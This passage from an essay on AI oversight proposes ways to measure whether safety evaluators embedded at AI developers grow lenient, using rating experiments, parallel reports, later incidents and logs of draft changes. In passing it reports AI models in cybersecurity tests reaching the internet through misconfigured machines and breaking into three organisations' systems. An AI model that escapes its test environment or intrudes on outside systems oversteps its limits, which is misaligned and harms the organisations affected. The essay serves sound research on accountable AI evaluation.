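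| Three ties varied separately, everyone rating both | 210 | 76 |

The last row assumes that the effects of the ties add up. If contact biases only people who are also members, its average effect is half as large, and the experiment would probably not detect it.

Embedded teams have about six people. Six evaluators rating both developers' files would have roughly a one in eight chance of detecting a bias of 0.3, and could reliably detect only a bias of about 1.1 or more. Reaching 53 evaluators would take nine such teams. Even nine teams may not be enough, because teammates influence each other. If their biases correlate at 0.2, a team of six provides only as much information as three people working separately, since 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3.

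METR has about two dozen technical staff, so most participants would have to be security professionals and machine learning researchers from elsewhere. The full experiment would take 210 people three days each, or 126 person-weeks, which is somewhat more than Apollo Research's single engagement at OpenAI took. It would be better to start by giving 53 people all three ties, which would take about 32 person-weeks, and test the ties separately only if a bias appears.

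Finding no bias would be reassuring about short visits but not about four-month ones. Evaluation organisations could extend the test by randomly assigning staff to developers and giving everyone the same files on arrival and before leaving. With a dozen new people a year, the total would reach 53 people in the fifth year.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest another way to test people in their ordinary work. They would mix in simulated cases, as forensic laboratories do, without telling evaluators which cases are tests. An evaluator's employer could plant a few logs each month and see whether the evaluator catches fewer of them as the placement goes on. Someone at the developer would have to help plant the logs and keep them secret. Boredom could also lower the catch rate, so some of the planted logs should come from another company for comparison.

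### Parallel reports on the same model

Without an experiment, the obvious approach is to compare the reports of an embedded team and an external team that assess the same model at the same time. The main confound is that the two teams see different evidence, which can make the embedded team's report either milder or harsher.

To separate leniency from differences in evidence, a fresh outside team could rate the embedded team's whole file. Suppose the embedded team rates the severity of a monitoring gap 5 out of 10, the external team rates it 7, and the fresh team, using the embedded team's file, rates it 5.5. Evidence then explains 1.5 points of the 2-point difference, and leniency may explain the other 0.5. The external team shouldn't rate the file, because people who have already written down a 7 tend to stay near it.

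Anthropic has already shared material in a form that would suit this. It supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so a study could give each version to a different group of reviewers. It also helps when evaluators mark which conclusions depend on confidential material, as METR tries to do in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, because readers can then compare two reports on only the other conclusions. But a shared file can't reveal a test that the embedded team never ran, so this method will miss leniency in how hard the team looked for faults.

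The closest thing to a parallel pair so far is METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one based on the document alone and the other written with access to the company's internal data. They cover different sections, so their verdicts can't be compared. The reviews were also done under different terms. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed theirs, although it made no redactions.

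METR and OpenAI also wrote separate reports on the Hugging Face break-in, but agreement between the two would prove little. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI had drawn on its investigators' findings, though they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

### Verdicts and later incidents

A lenient evaluator should pass more systems that go on to fail, so researchers could in principle use later incidents to test AI evaluators' verdicts, as they used recalls to test medical device inspections.

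In March, METR concluded that none of the vulnerabilities it had found at Anthropic severely undermined the major claims in the company's sabotage risk report. Charnock and colleagues describe Anthropic's later disclosure that models in its cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured machines and broken into three organisations' systems. Counting this against METR's conclusion would be unfair, because its evaluator had tested only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. An incident helps to assess an evaluator's conclusion only if it falls within what the evaluator claimed to have checked.

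The worst confound is that an evaluator's verdict affects what the developer does next. A developer may fix the faults described in a harsh report, and the evaluator then looks alarmist. Better monitoring also uncovers more incidents, which makes a careful company look worse.

Incidents are also rare. If 5% of systems passed by fair evaluators later had an incident, compared with 8% of those passed by lenient evaluators, researchers would need about 1,050 passing verdicts from each group to show the difference. The study of device recalls used thousands of inspections.

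Evaluators could produce more evidence in the same period by forecasting smaller events, such as whether any agent will run unmonitored for more than an hour in the next 90 days. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 independent events a 5% chance each and 10 of them happen. If the forecasts were right, 10 or more would happen only about 3% of the time. An evaluator can be too optimistic without being lenient, though, so outsiders with the same file should forecast the same events.

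### Changes between draft and final report

Evaluators could also log every change they make after the developer sees a draft. METR disclosed that it changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. Its awareness that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future also affected its judgement calls during drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. Changes of emphasis matter because experts may find it easiest to favour their side through emphasis.

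Readers can't judge the changes for themselves from a description like that. METR (2026) went further in March by publishing two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences.

Raters could measure bias from such a log by reading the old and new wording of each passage in random order and picking the one more favorable to the developer. If there is no bias, they should pick the new wording about half the time. They would be unlikely to pick it in 27 or more of 40 changes by chance.

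But even a perfectly fair evaluator would probably fail this test, because a developer that reads a draft has good reason to point out mistakes that make it look bad and little reason to mention those that flatter it. Honest corrections will therefore mostly go in its favour. Conclusions should also change when the data do, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after reading their drafts, to clear up questions about the data and supply more transcripts. The log should therefore record who asked for each change, why, and whether new evidence came with it. A reviewer from outside the developer could look for mistakes that flatter the developer.

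The fairest comparison would be between embedded evaluators' drafts and external evaluators' drafts that the same developer had reviewed. If embedded evaluators accept more softening of their findings without new evidence, that would suggest their placement is the cause, although a developer may also make better-informed objections to people who know its systems.

A log that starts with the first draft doesn't show what the evaluator left out before writing that draft. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators record a plan before testing begins, and document and justify later changes. That would at least expose planned tests that nobody ran. But if the evaluator was already fond of the developer when writing the plan, the plan itself could be biased, and the log would not show it.
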